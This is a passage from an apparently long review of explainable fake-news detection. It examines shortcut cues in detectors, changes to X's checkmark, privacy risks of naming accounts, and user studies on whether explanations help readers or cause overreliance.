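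To measure how much detectors gain from familiar events, Wu and Hooi compared two ways of dividing the data. The usual way assigns posts to training and test sets at random, so most events appear in both. The other keeps all posts about an event on the same side. These are the ranges of accuracy across the eight detectors, averaged over 20 runs:

| Collection | Events mixed | Events separated |
|---|---|---|
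| Twitter15 | 74.0–89.2% | 30.5–42.8% |
| Twitter16 | 72.7–90.2% | 28.8–44.3% |
| PHEME | 58.3–69.2% | 37.3–43.4% |

The drop is more than 40 percentage points on the two Twitter collections and more than 20 on PHEME, though the paper's abstract gives the 40% figure without distinguishing between the collections. Lu and Li also divided their tweets at random, so GCAN's reported accuracy may partly reflect events that also appeared in its training data. One of its highlighted words, "pipeline", looks like the subject of a particular story. Lu and Li list removing event-specific features as future work.

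Wu and Hooi's remedy adds information about the publisher's other posts. With training and test events kept separate, it raised accuracy by 19.0 points on Twitter15, 20.6 on Twitter16 and 2.9 on PHEME. But most publishers in Twitter15 had posts with only one label, and some of the merged data came from verified media accounts. The detector may therefore have learned which publishers belong to which source, which would also explain why the gain is much smaller on PHEME. Separating publishers as well as events between training and test data would test this.

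### Tone and wording

Separating events doesn't remove cues such as an angry tone, which can occur in any story. In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested seven detectors on 16 datasets for reliance on sentiment, style, topic and perplexity (how predictable the wording is to a language model). For each cue, they reversed its link with the label between the training and test data. For example, most misinformation might be negative in tone and most real news positive in the training set, and the reverse in the test set. This change wouldn't affect a detector that ignored tone.

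The table gives the accuracy of DeBERTa, a pretrained language model with a small classifier on top. The first number in each pair comes from a random training set of the same size, and the second from the reversed arrangement.

| Collection | Sentiment | Style | Topic | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHEME | 89.7 → 31.0 | 85.4 → 70.7 | 79.7 → 64.1 | 82.5 → 42.1 |
| Twitter15 | 85.0 → 35.0 | 90.6 → 62.5 | 73.9 → 47.8 | 80.8 → 30.8 |
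| Twitter16 | 75.0 → 25.0 | 88.2 → 41.2 | 78.9 → 52.6 | 64.7 → 41.2 |
| PolitiFact | 90.0 → 85.0 | 92.9 → 85.7 | 100.0 → 94.3 | 97.1 → 77.1 |
| GossipCop | 47.6 → 57.1 | 82.5 → 70.0 | 88.2 → 85.3 | 79.1 → 25.6 |

These percentages are consistent with test sets of only 14 to 64 items, so a small change may come from a single article. The large drops on the three rumour collections are harder to explain this way.

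Wan and colleagues then had the language model Llama 3 plant cues by rewriting both real and fake items. It rewrote them in a general way, changed their sentiment, tone or word choice, or imitated an author of a certain age or gender. DeBERTa's average accuracy fell from 80.2% to between 6.4% and 19.2% for the general, sentiment, tone and word-choice rewrites. Guessing would have done far better, so the detector must have learned the planted cue and followed it to the wrong label. The accuracy of three detectors designed to resist such biases also fell, from 77–78% to between 7% and 23%. The detectors became more confident as their predictions got worse, so a moderator can't rely on low confidence as a warning.

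Mistral and Llama 3, two language models that judged the items from a prompt alone, lost at most about six points. Neither had been trained on the rigged data, so they had no opportunity to learn the cue, and their original accuracy was only 54% and 59%. Their small losses are therefore weak support for Wan and colleagues' conclusion that such detectors are robust to shortcuts. As a stress test, the experiment shows how readily trained detectors pick up a cue that predicts the label, but it can't show how often they do so in ordinary use.

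The proposed remedy has a language model rewrite every item before it reaches the detector, both in training and in use. The rewriting can paraphrase the text, summarise it, or make its sentiment neutral. For a detector based on BERT, paraphrasing raised accuracy from 7.0% to 63.4% when the cue was word choice, and summarising raised it from 9.1% to 40.0% when the cue was sentiment. Both results remain well below the original 78.1%. When the cue was the author's supposed age or gender, rewriting lowered accuracy slightly.

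Rewriting posts also complicates highlights, because the detector's input may include words the poster never wrote. A display would have to show the rewritten text or trace each word back to the original. Rewriting is also unlikely to help with event cues, since a good summary of a post about Paul Walker would still include his name.

### When removing the obvious cue changes little

Wu and Hooi found these cues by starting from a suspicion about the data, as did Wan and colleagues. Neither team used highlights. Highlights can help a developer find unsuspected cues and check whether a particular detector uses suspected ones, but removing a highlighted cue may not fix the detector.

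In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) audited the ISOT news collection, which Siwek and colleagues used to compare explanation methods. The name "Reuters" appears in 99.2% of its real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. A classifier that reads only the topic field separates the two classes perfectly because real and fake articles share no topic labels. Under the usual random split, 19.4% of the test articles also appear in the training data.

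When Verma removed the agency's name, the topic field and the duplicates, the F1 score of a simple word-based classifier fell only from 0.994 to 0.981. Deleting the 1,000 highest-weighted words still left it at 0.926. The classifier had apparently learned one news agency's house style, which no short highlight can show because it is spread over thousands of ordinary words. A developer who found "Reuters", deleted it and saw good test scores would wrongly think the problem was solved.

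F1 fell from 0.991 to 0.807 on unfamiliar topics. Most of that fall came from a different mix of real and fake articles in the test set and a decision threshold that no longer suited it. With the original mix restored, F1 was 0.943. Splits by event need the same correction, because moving a whole event also moves all its labels. DistilBERT, a stronger language model, scored 0.999 on familiar topics but only 0.689 on unfamiliar ones with the mix restored. None of the three models Verma tried on LIAR, a separate collection of short political claims, did better than always guessing the larger class.

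### From many highlights to one tested suspicion

A single highlight rarely shows that a reason is bad, because "pipeline" is a perfectly sensible word to find in a story about a pipeline. The pattern appears only over many items. An audit could proceed as follows:

1. **Collect.** Compute highlights for several hundred posts with a method that has passed the removal tests. Include correct and wrong predictions, and posts from events outside the training data.
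2. **Group.** For each highlighted word, count the posts, the events and the labels. Do the same for the publisher and for the collection that each post came from. Tally account traits separately.
3. **Write down a suspicion** that could turn out to be wrong, such as "the detector labels posts 'fake' because they mention the pipeline".
4. **Change that one feature** in new posts, leave everything else alone, and run the detector again. Make an unrelated change of the same size for comparison.
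5. **Retrain** without the cue, then test on separate events and, if possible, on a collection that someone else built.

An invented tally shows what grouping adds:

| Highlighted word | Posts | Events | Share labelled "fake" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "pipeline" | 25 | 1 | 100% |
| "breaking" | 60 | 38 | 72% |
| "photo" | 30 | 4 | 90% |

"Pipeline" probably identifies one story. "Breaking" occurs across many stories, so it may be a writing habit associated with false news in this collection, but it has no bearing on whether a claim is true. "Photo" is a reason to check the four events and their labels, in case one resembles the MH17 error.

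The change in step 4 should keep the claim the same. Replacing "Paul Walker" with another actor's name would turn a true report into a false one, so an accurate detector ought to change its label. Replacing the name with "the Fast and Furious actor" preserves the claim. If the probability of "true" then falls much more than it does after an equally long change elsewhere in the post, the detector relies on the name. The developer should also try the name in false claims, where it ought not to raise that probability.

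Some cues need a different check. If the developer suspects the number of reposts or the topic field, they can train a tiny classifier on that feature alone, as Wu and Hooi and Verma did. If it predicts the labels well, the collection contains the cue, even if no highlight shows it. For a cue like sentiment, the developer can test whether training has made the detector better at classifying sentiment. Wan and colleagues found improvements of up to 26.7% after training on texts with planted sentiment.

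### Account traits and their changing meaning

The same procedure works for accounts, but an account's trait is harder to interpret than a word. With GCAN, for example, a developer can change the highlighted accounts' verification status in the input and see whether the label changes. The link weights depend on the same features, so the developer has to recompute the whole graph after each change.

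A change in the label would show that the detector relies on the account's verification status, but not what the account's owner intended. A new account may belong to someone who has just joined. A person may repost a story within minutes because they follow its author closely or want others to help check it.

Traits can also change their meaning while the data column keeps its name. The blue checkmark on Twitter, now X, is the clearest case:

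| From | What a blue checkmark showed |
|---|---|
| 2009 | Twitter had checked that the account belonged to the person or organisation it named |
| November 2022 | Either that older check or a paid subscription |
| April 2023 | Increasingly only a paid subscription, as the company withdrew the older checkmarks |

X now states on its help page that the checkmark doesn't mean the company has verified the holder's identity. To get one, an account needs a subscription, a confirmed phone number and no signs of deception. A missing checkmark is now ambiguous too, because subscribers have been able to hide it since August 2023, according to AFP's *X lets users hide once-vaunted Twitter blue check; Musk offers legal aid* (2023). Accounts also lose it temporarily after changing their name or photo.

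GCAN dates from 2020, so its training data used the older checkmark. If a platform ran it on today's accounts, the checkmark input would mostly show who pays. Accuracy on the old test tweets would not change, so only a test on recent posts could reveal the problem. Even in the original data, an account's follower count or checkmark may differ from what it was when the person retweeted the story, because Lu and Li downloaded the profiles later, using the user IDs in the older collections.

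Paid checkmarks may also affect features that have nothing to do with verification. X gives subscribers' replies priority, and BEUC, a European consumer organisation, writes that the platform's algorithm seems to boost subscribers' posts. If so, a subscription could change who sees a story early and how far it spreads.

People who read a highlight can misunderstand it for the same reason. BEUC notes that X changed the checkmark's meaning but not its appearance, and that many users still see it as a sign of trust. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* explains that the Commission imposed the fine in December 2025, partly because it considered the checkmark misleading. X offered changes in March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s X to Alter Verification System in Europe, Commission Says* (2026), and now calls users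 with the checkmark "Premium" instead of "verified" in the European Economic Area. Cook and Chan's *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026) reports that X is still contesting the decision in court, with support from the US government.

Other platforms change their badges as well. *Meta's new "Facebook Verified" badge* (Babbs and Stewardson, 2026) discusses one that Meta offers for free. A dataset that combined both platforms under "verified" would mix paying customers with people who had passed a different check. It's safer to record what the badge required on the date of the post, and to display "paid subscriber" instead of "verified". Developers should repeat the switching test whenever a platform changes its rules.

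Outside auditors need the account data to do this. Under a plan described in the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X must give eligible researchers free access to public data and stop prohibiting them from collecting it. X has six months from July 2026 to carry out the plan. The board of national regulators judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of how X proposed to audit it.

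### What can go wrong when a display names accounts

The detector's errors alone make it dangerous to use highlights to inspect "suspicious users", as Lu and Li propose. If GCAN's reported precision on Twitter16 is accurate, about 24 of every 100 tweets it labels "fake" are true. If the display named five accounts for each of these 100 tweets, 120 of the 500 names would belong to people who had shared a true story.

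A much larger share of flagged posts would be true on a real platform than in the two-class version of Twitter16, where about half the tweets are fake. If one post in twenty were fake and the detector made errors at the same rates, about 86% of the posts it flagged would be true. Even when the label is right, the highlight may have picked the wrong accounts, and sharing a false story isn't evidence of bad intent.

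A list of names also exposes behaviour that people may not expect anyone to collect. A repost about an illness, a strike or a religious dispute can reveal a lot about a person, especially when seen with their other reposts. Lu and Li note that many users hide or delete records of their interactions, but a saved highlight would preserve a repost even after the user had deleted it.

These errors may affect some groups more than others. Newcomers are more likely to have short biographies, few followers and recent accounts, and people who fear harassment may deliberately reveal little about themselves. If a detector treats those traits as signs that a story is fake, it will highlight these people more often even when the story is true. A platform can check for this by comparing how often the detector highlights members of each group on true posts and how often it wrongly flags posts they share.

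The experiment by Wan and colleagues doesn't show whether detectors treat authors of different ages or genders fairly. The detectors' accuracy hardly changed when Llama 3 imitated such authors, but human judges could barely tell which age or gender it was imitating. Their agreement with the intended age or gender was 0.035, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Coordinated groups can also exploit a list of highlighted accounts. Once they know which traits get an account highlighted, they can adapt their profiles. They can share an accurate story in large numbers to make it look suspicious, and they may try to get a rival's account listed. A platform should therefore investigate sudden changes in the list and should not penalize accounts automatically for appearing on it.

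### Showing traits instead of identities

For most purposes, a display can describe the accounts without naming them. It might state that 18 of the first 40 reposts came from accounts less than a month old, when the usual number is 6. This shows a moderator the pattern the detector may have used and whether that pattern is unusual. A developer looking for shortcuts also needs only the accounts' traits, because they are checking how the detector treats new accounts in general.

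Describing accounts by their traits doesn't guarantee anonymity, because anyone with the list of reposts could identify an account from its exact follower count and joining date. A public display should therefore use broad ranges and leave out very small groups. Describing traits can also encourage prejudice against everyone who has them. For example, the wording should make clear that the detector responded to new accounts, without implying that new accounts spread lies.

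| | Traits, in broad ranges | Identities |
|---|---|---|
| Finding shortcuts | Sufficient in most cases | Rarely needed |
| Finding accounts that act together | Shows similar profiles, but not whether the same accounts recur | Needed, though codes can replace names at first |
| Harm to one person from an error | Lower, if others can't work out who it is | High |
| Checking and correcting an error | Difficult for the person affected | Possible, if the platform informs them |

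People investigating coordinated activity need to know whether the same accounts keep appearing together. They can start with a random code for each account and ask for the names only when they have independent evidence, such as many accounts posting the same text within seconds. The platform should record who looked up the names and delete the lists after a fixed period. If it acts against an account, it should tell the owner what the evidence was and allow an appeal to someone who can examine more than the highlight.

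## Whether explanations make readers more accurate

To test whether explanations help readers, researchers randomly assign people to see one or not, ask everyone to judge claims that fact-checkers have already settled, and compare how often each group is right. The result depends heavily on what the comparison group sees. If that group sees nothing from the AI, the explanation group has both the reasons and a strong hint about the answer as advantages. If everyone sees the AI's label and only some people also see reasons, any difference comes from the reasons. Published gains are large compared with no AI help, but small or uncertain compared with a label alone.

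### Explaining the wording, the speaker or both

In *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection*, Gong and colleagues had 213 US residents each judge eight COVID-19 claims from PolitiFact. People judged each claim before and after reading an explanation, while a control group judged the claims without any AI output.

GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, wrote the explanations. For a "content" explanation, the researchers told it to judge the claim from its language alone. For a "social" explanation, they told it to use the speaker's name, job, party and record of accuracy, and the occasion of the claim. PolitiFact has no data on reposts, so the social explanations describe the person who made the claim, not the accounts that spread it. The results therefore can't show whether highlighting those accounts helps.

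One true claim was that no city in New York state could quarantine itself without state approval. According to the content explanation, the absolute word "No" was a sign of oversimplification. According to the social explanation, the governor, who made the claim at a news conference, would know the rules. Gong and colleagues call such explanations misaligned because they point to different answers.

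| What people saw | People | Accuracy | Usefulness rating (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 44 | 57.7% | – |
| Content explanation | 40 | 73.1% | 4.39 |
| Social explanation | 43 | 70.6% | 4.55 |
| Both, in agreement | 41 | 85.1% | 5.74 |
| Both, in conflict | 45 | 60.6% | 4.84 |

Content and social explanations did about equally well, and the small gain in accuracy from conflicting explanations was not statistically significant. People rated conflicting explanations as more useful than either kind alone but were right less often with them, so a designer who relied on these ratings would choose the less effective display.

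The researchers withheld the verdicts from all participants so that they would think about the explanations instead of copying an answer. But each explanation gave reasons to think the claim was true or false, and a screening question checked whether people had noticed which. The experiment therefore compares a hint with reasons to no hint. GPT-4o's overall verdicts were right on 67% of the claims in the pool from which the researchers drew their material, so showing people only the verdict might have produced part of the gain.

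### How often the explanations were right

When two explanations conflict, exactly one is right, so half the explanations the conflict group read were wrong. Explanations that agree are either both right or both wrong, so the 85.1% could mean that agreement helps people reason, or just that the agreeing explanations were usually correct.

Gong and colleagues don't report how often the explanations they showed were right. For the wider pool, they report that GPT-4o's verdict was right on 43.7% of the claims with agreeing explanations and 87.2% of those with conflicting ones. Someone who always followed agreeing explanations from this pool would have been right less than half the time. The reported overall rate of 67% fits these two figures better as printed than if they had been swapped by mistake. About 42% of the pairs agreed, so the printed figures imply an overall rate of 69%, and the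 swapped ones 62%.

If people followed the explanations, the claims in the experiment can't have been typical of that pool. All three agreeing pairs that the paper prints as examples point to the right answer. The scores are also evidence that the claims were atypical. With eight claims per person, the published average and standard deviation for the agreement group are possible only if 33 people got seven claims right and the other eight people got six. If each answer had the same independent 85% chance of being right, the standard deviation would have been about 13 percentage points instead of 5. If everyone in the group saw the same claims, the most likely reason for the narrow spread is that one claim misled almost everybody while the others were easy, either in themselves or because their explanations were correct.

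Differences between the claims may explain much of the result. Each claim had one content and one social explanation, which either agreed or conflicted, so the agreement and conflict groups must have judged different claims. Claims whose wording and speaker both look suspicious may be easier to judge, even without explanations. The published counts don't quite fit two separate sets of claims, however. Eight agreeing and eight conflicting COVID-19 claims would make 16, but only 12 of the 24 selected claims were about COVID-19.

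The study used a before-and-after design, so if the explanations had raised the agreement group's accuracy from 57.7% to 85.1%, at least 27% of its answers would have had to change, which is more than two out of eight. But Gong and colleagues report that people in every group were generally reluctant to change their answers, and that the rate of change didn't differ significantly between groups. Much of the agreement group's lead may therefore have existed before anyone read an explanation. Each group's accuracy before reading would show whether it did, but the results table gives only one accuracy per group.

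The paper recommends making the two explanations agree, for instance by rewriting the one that contradicts the final verdict, though it warns that this could create "artificial coherence". The evidence doesn't support such rewriting. It would make an explanation less faithful to what the model found, and when the verdict is wrong, both explanations would support it. Rewriting would also be needed often, since 58% of GPT-4o's pairs conflicted.

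### When the explanations appear one after the other

The follow-up experiment had 231 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk and added political claims. Participants read one explanation and answered, then read the other and answered again. They no longer judged a claim before seeing any explanation.

| What people saw | COVID-19 | Politics |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 47.7% | 56.5% |
| Content, then social in agreement | 73.7% | 70.2% |
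| Social, then content in agreement | 68.8% | 77.8% |
| Content, then social in conflict | 31.6% | 29.3% |
| Social, then content in conflict | 35.3% | 22.2% |

People who saw conflicting explanations scored 12 to 34 points below the control group in this experiment, after scoring 3 points above it in the earlier one. Gong and colleagues present the results as confirming their earlier findings, since agreeing explanations again went with high accuracy and conflicting ones brought no significant improvement, but "no improvement" understates the change. They left the control group out of their statistical tests, so they never tested the gap.

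Confusion alone is unlikely to explain scores of 22% to 35%. Choosing between two conflicting explanations at random gives 50% accuracy. Always trusting the content explanation, or always the social one, should give a similar result, because the researchers balanced which of them matched GPT-4o's verdict. Something must therefore have consistently drawn people towards the wrong answer. Misleading claims could have done this, as could the new procedure, which removed the initial judgement that people had mostly stuck to before.

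The order of the explanations made no significant difference to accuracy. For COVID-19 claims, though, it affected a score that also counts how confident people were. When the social explanation came first, people scored 51 points higher if the two explanations agreed than if they conflicted. When the content explanation came first, the difference was only 8 points. The researchers suggest that information about a speaker encourages quick judgements, which a later explanation can easily sway. The pattern did not appear for political claims, so the idea needs another test before anyone designs a display around it.

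In written answers, some people relied mainly on the speaker's record and others on the wording. A few became less certain after reading both. One wrote, "I still don't really know", which is reasonable when the evidence conflicts.

### Adding reasons to a label

A platform that runs a detector already has a label to show, so it needs to know what the explanation adds. Writing $A_0$ for people's accuracy with no AI, $A_L$ with a bare label and $A_{LE}$ with a label and an explanation, the total gain splits into two parts:

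$$A_{LE} - A_0 = (A_L - A_0) + (A_{LE} - A_L)$$

The experiments by Gong and colleagues have no group that saw a label without an explanation, so they can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the label. Seo, Xiong and Lee (2019) included such a group in *Trust It or Not*. They showed 624 people eight political headlines each, half of them fake. One group saw no warnings, and the other three saw a warning under every fake headline. The warning was attributed to fact-checkers in one group and to a machine learning algorithm in the other two. One of the algorithm groups also saw a small bar chart with ratings for the reliability of the source and the truthfulness of the content and the pictures.

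| Warning | Fake headlines judged inaccurate | Real headlines judged accurate | Sensitivity ($d'$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 44.8% | 1.20 |
| Fact-checkers | 73.9% | 42.5% | 1.33 |
| Algorithm | 73.8% | 39.8% | 1.26 |
| Algorithm with bar chart | 78.3% | 43.0% | 1.41 |

Of the 8.2-point total gain on fake headlines, 3.7 points came from the plain warning and 4.5 from the chart. The last column measures how well people told fake from real, so calling everything fake earns no credit. The measure is $d' = z(H) - z(F)$, where $H$ and $F$ are the shares of fake and real headlines, respectively, that people judged inaccurate, and $z$ converts a share to a position on the normal curve.

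Readers who saw the warning with the chart did better on this measure than readers who saw no warning, though the difference was barely significant ($p = 0.048$). Seo and colleagues didn't test the difference between the chart warning and the plain algorithm warning. It is 0.15, about 1.4 times its standard error assuming the groups had equal variance, so it could easily be due to chance.

The chart may also have helped by indicating how reliable the news source was. The researchers had removed the source from every headline in this experiment, but one of the chart's bars rated its reliability. In their earlier experiment with 552 people, 59% had named the source as the most important factor in judging a headline. An explanation that restores useful information can make readers more accurate without helping them understand the algorithm, and in this experiment there was no algorithm because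 the researchers had made up the ratings.

That earlier experiment kept the sources and had no chart. A plain algorithm warning made no significant difference, even when it stated that the algorithm was 97% accurate. A warning from fact-checkers did help, but this effect disappeared in the experiment without sources. Where warnings helped, they did not teach readers to recognise fake news themselves. When people judged new headlines without warnings a few minutes later, the group that had seen the chart did no better than the control group.

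Epstein, Foppiani and colleagues (2021), in *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?*, made a similar comparison but measured how likely people said they were to share headlines. They had 1,473 Americans rate 20 headlines on a scale from 1 to 6. Some people saw the false headlines with labels attributed to an imaginary system that combined AI with ratings by ordinary users. Others saw the same labels with a description of how the system worked.

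Without labels, people rated true headlines 0.27 points higher for sharing than false ones. Labels alone widened this gap by 0.135, and labels with the description widened it by 0.217. The description therefore increased the labels' effect by 0.082, or about 60%, but this increase was not statistically significant ($p = 0.110$). Epstein and colleagues say the explanation "roughly doubled" the effect, though they acknowledge that a conclusive answer would need a larger study. Every label had the same description, so readers couldn't learn from it why a particular headline was false.

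### Same scores, different pictures

In *XAI in Automated Fact-Checking?*, Lim and Perrault (2023) come closest to testing the highlights that detectors produce. They showed 180 people 12 political headlines, each labeled "true" or "false" by a supposed automated fact-checker. Thirty people saw only the labels. Each of five other groups of 30 also saw a mock-up of one type of explanation: word scores in the style of LIME, SHAP or attention; excerpts from social media comments; or excerpts from other news articles.

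The researchers scored people's agreement with the label from 1 to 4. They did this by comparing people's answers with the true verdict, so the labels must have been correct throughout, and more agreement also meant more accuracy. Agreement averaged 3.24 with the label alone, 3.49 with the SHAP display and 3.21 with the attention display. Only the SHAP display did significantly better than the label alone.

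The three word displays used the same scores, so differences in attribution quality can't explain their different results. The LIME and SHAP displays used different colours for words that pointed towards "true" and words that pointed towards "false", while the attention display used one colour for both. Lim and Perrault suggest that showing direction by colour made the explanation more convincing. A team comparing two attribution methods with readers should therefore display both in the same style, because differences in the graphics may otherwise affect the results.

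The reported significance overstates how certain the SHAP display's advantage is. The effect sizes in the paper match a test on 360 scores, which would be two per person, one for true news and one for false. Treating two scores from one person as independent makes a difference look more reliable than it is. The SHAP and LIME displays also made people's agreement scores more alike. The researchers interpret this as reliance on the explanations, but careful reliance can't be distinguished from blind reliance when every label is correct.

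None of the displays significantly changed people's willingness to share the news. Of the comments on the explanations, 52% were positive and 27% were negative. Some people found the same design clear and others found it confusing, and 17% expressed distrust, often because they suspected political bias.

### Highlights against written reasons

*Beyond Transparency* (Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues, 2025) compared highlights with written explanations. Everyone saw news articles with details such as the source and date, along with an AI's rating of their truthfulness. One group saw nothing else. Another also saw a readability score and passages highlighted in yellow for claims worth checking and cyan for emotional language. A third group read explanations written by people, based partly on Snopes.

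The paper gives two sample sizes, 406 and 433. Six hundred people took part and the researchers excluded 167, leaving 433. *Evaluating Human-Centered AI Explanations* (2024), an earlier paper from the same project, divides the 433 into 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists. The three groups of 133, 140 and 133 total 406, so they contain only the crowdworkers, although the 2025 abstract describes the 406 as including journalists.

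These papers also shouldn't count as separate evidence. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, describes the 2025 paper as continuing that project and also drawing on *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection* (Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues, 2024).

The 2025 paper plots accuracy but doesn't give numbers for each group or a significance test. Accuracy was generally high. The group with written reasons had the highest median, but accuracy also varied more within that group. According to the abstract, explanations "do not consistently improve" performance, but according to the results section, they contribute to higher performance. Without the numbers, only the abstract's more cautious claim is safe to rely on.

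The evidence on people's impressions of the system is much clearer. The published test statistics and group sizes imply that a randomly chosen person from the highlights group would rate the system as more useful than someone from the label-only group about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The figure for written reasons is about 67%. Ratings of how easy the system was to understand followed almost the same pattern. The difference between highlights and written reasons was not statistically significant.

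About 20% of the label-only group asked for more explanation of how the AI reached its rating, compared with 10% of those who saw highlights and 8% of those who saw written reasons. So people want explanations and like having them. When asked how they usually judge an article, about 69% mentioned the reputation of its source, and the most common request was for more information about the source, which highlighting emotional words doesn't provide.

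### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the different comparisons. The table lists what each study's comparison group had and what the explanation added.

| Study | Comparison group saw | Who or what made the explanation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues, COVID-19 claims | Nothing | GPT-4o | Up 13 to 27 points, except when explanations conflicted |
| Seo and colleagues, chart experiment | Algorithm warning | Researchers, with invented ratings | Up 4.5 points on fake headlines, not tested |
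| Epstein and colleagues | Label | Researchers, describing an imaginary system | Small improvement in sharing, not significant |
| Lim and Perrault | Label | Researchers, as mock-ups | Higher for one display out of five |
| Schmitt and colleagues | AI rating | Highlights, or reasons written by people | No consistent gain in accuracy |

Explanations that use outside facts may help readers more than those that describe wording. *Beyond Detection* (2025) tested explanations from ED2D, a system in which several AI agents debate a claim using evidence. When ED2D's verdict was right, readers became about as accurate as those who read an expert fact-check, and reading both worked best. But this gain, too, was measured against a control group, and the explanations made readers less accurate when the verdict was wrong.

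In most of these experiments, the explanation didn't come from the model whose label people saw. An exception is Rai's bachelor's thesis, *Using Back-Propagation based Highlights as an Explanation in Human Fake News Detection*, which tested highlights calculated from a trained fake-news model. Readers who saw the highlights were slightly more accurate on average than readers who didn't, but the difference was not statistically significant. None of the experiments showed readers the accounts that had reposted an item. SureFact's subgraphs did include users, but the test of them had only six judges.

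Recent studies address narrower questions. *It Matters How You Say It* (2026) studies how the rhetorical form of an AI's answer affects people's reasoning. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), all participants see the AI's prediction, its estimated certainty and two source documents, and some also get an explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty. Because everyone sees the same evidence, the effect of an explanation isn't confused with the effect of seeing additional facts.

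A team testing its own highlights could compare four groups: the post alone, the post with a label, the label with highlighted words, and the label with highlighted words and account traits. All four should judge the same posts, and the labels should be wrong as often as they are in real use. Seo and colleagues found a difference of 0.15 in $d'$ between the two algorithm warnings they tested. For an 80% chance of detecting a benefit of that size over a bare label, the team would need roughly 600 people per group, compared with about 155 in that study.

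## Whether explanations help people catch a wrong label

People who trust a detector more follow its labels more often, which does harm when a label is wrong. Their trust is well placed only if they accept the right labels and reject the wrong ones. *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* and Schmitt and colleagues both report average accuracy as their main result. This combines accuracy when the label is right with accuracy when it is wrong, so it can hide a loss in one of them.

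Suppose a detector labels 100 posts "fake" or "true" and gets 80 right. Reviewers see each label and accept or overturn it. Without highlights, they accept 90% of the right labels and overturn 50% of the wrong ones. With highlights, they accept 96% of the right labels and overturn 30% of the wrong ones.

| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted (out of 80) | 72 | 76.8 |
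| Wrong labels overturned (out of 20) | 10 | 6 |
| Correct decisions (out of 100) | 82 | 82.8 |
| All labels accepted (out of 100) | 82 | 90.8 |

With the highlights, reviewers miss 14 wrong labels instead of 10, and catching wrong labels was the main reason to employ them. A platform that measured only accuracy would still keep the highlights, and they would look even better if it measured trust by how often reviewers accept a label.

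The sensitivity measure $d'$ from the previous section, applied to telling right labels from wrong ones, falls slightly from 1.28 to 1.23. The highlights made reviewers more willing to accept any label, without making them better at judging which labels were right.

Whether this raises accuracy depends on the detector. If a share $q$ of its labels is right, and reviewers accept a share $a$ of the right labels and overturn a share $c$ of the wrong ones, then

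$$\text{accuracy} = qa + (1-q)c$$

The highlights raise $a$ by 0.06 and lower $c$ by 0.20, so accuracy rises only if $q$ is above about 0.77. With a detector that is right 70% of the time, the same highlights would lower accuracy from 78% to 76.2%. An experiment with a good detector could therefore lead researchers to recommend a display that lowers accuracy with a worse one.

### The figures a study has to report

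Researchers call accepting a wrong label overreliance and rejecting a right one underreliance. In the invented case, overreliance rises from 50% to 70% and underreliance falls from 10% to 4%. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how well people judge when to rely on AI advice. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported overreliance and only eight reported underreliance. Experiments in the wider literature probably report overreliance and underreliance even less often, because the review excluded those that measured only accuracy or agreement.

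Questionnaires about trust can't replace these rates. Raees and Papangelis point out that people may express high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them.

The two rates still don't show whether the label influenced anyone. A reviewer who accepts a wrong "true" label may have believed the post already. Some experiments therefore ask for a first judgement before showing the label, which allows two more precise measures:

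$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{cases where the person switches to the right answer}}{\text{cases where the first judgement was wrong and the label right}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{cases where the person keeps the right answer}}{\text{cases where the first judgement was right and the label wrong}}$$

Suppose the reviewers at first judged 12 of the 20 mislabelled posts correctly on their own and got the other eight wrong. If they kept ten of the 12 correct answers without highlights and six with them, their relative self-reliance, the share of correct first answers they kept, would fall from 83% to 50%.

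Asking people for their own judgement before they see the advice also changes their behaviour. Designers do this to make people think first, and Raees and Papangelis list such "cognitive forcing" among the few methods that improved reliance. An experiment that includes this step may therefore underestimate how much people over-rely on labels that a platform shows immediately.

A study of highlights should report the following for each display, including the label alone:

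- how many right and wrong labels people saw, with "fake" and "true" counted separately
- the share of right labels they accepted
- the share of wrong labels they overturned, with its own margin of error
- the first judgements, if the researchers collected them.

The margin of error matters because there are usually few wrong labels. A person who reviews 20 posts from an 80% accurate detector sees only about four wrong labels.

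### Highlighted words in hotel reviews

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2019) asked people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and crowdworkers wrote the deceptive ones. A simple word-based classifier got 87% of the 320 test reviews right. Eighty participants saw each version of the display. They judged 20 reviews each and earned a bonus for correct answers.

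The highlights marked the ten words in each review that had the largest weights in the classifier, with darker blue for larger weights. The classifier was linear, so it actually used these weights in its calculation. The colour didn't show which label a word counted towards.

| What people saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Review only | 51.1% |
| Label | 61.9% |
| Label and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
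| Label and highlighted words | 72.5% |
| Label and a statement that the classifier is 87% accurate | 74.6% |

People were 10.6 points more accurate with the label and highlights than with the label alone. They did slightly better still with one sentence about the classifier's accuracy, even though that sentence gave no information about the review. This suggests that the highlights helped largely by making people more likely to follow the label.

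People who saw highlights followed 78.7% of the classifier's labels and were right 72.5% of the time. Since the classifier was right 87% of the time, these published figures imply that people accepted about 79% of its right labels and 74% of its wrong ones, so they caught only about a quarter of its errors. Someone who followed 78.7% of the labels at random would have been right 71.2% of the time, so nearly all of the participants' success came from often following a good classifier.

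Lai and Tan also highlighted random words. People then followed 73.4% of the labels, significantly more than with no highlights, but fewer than with the real ones. So both the choice of words and the presence of colour affected how often people followed the labels.

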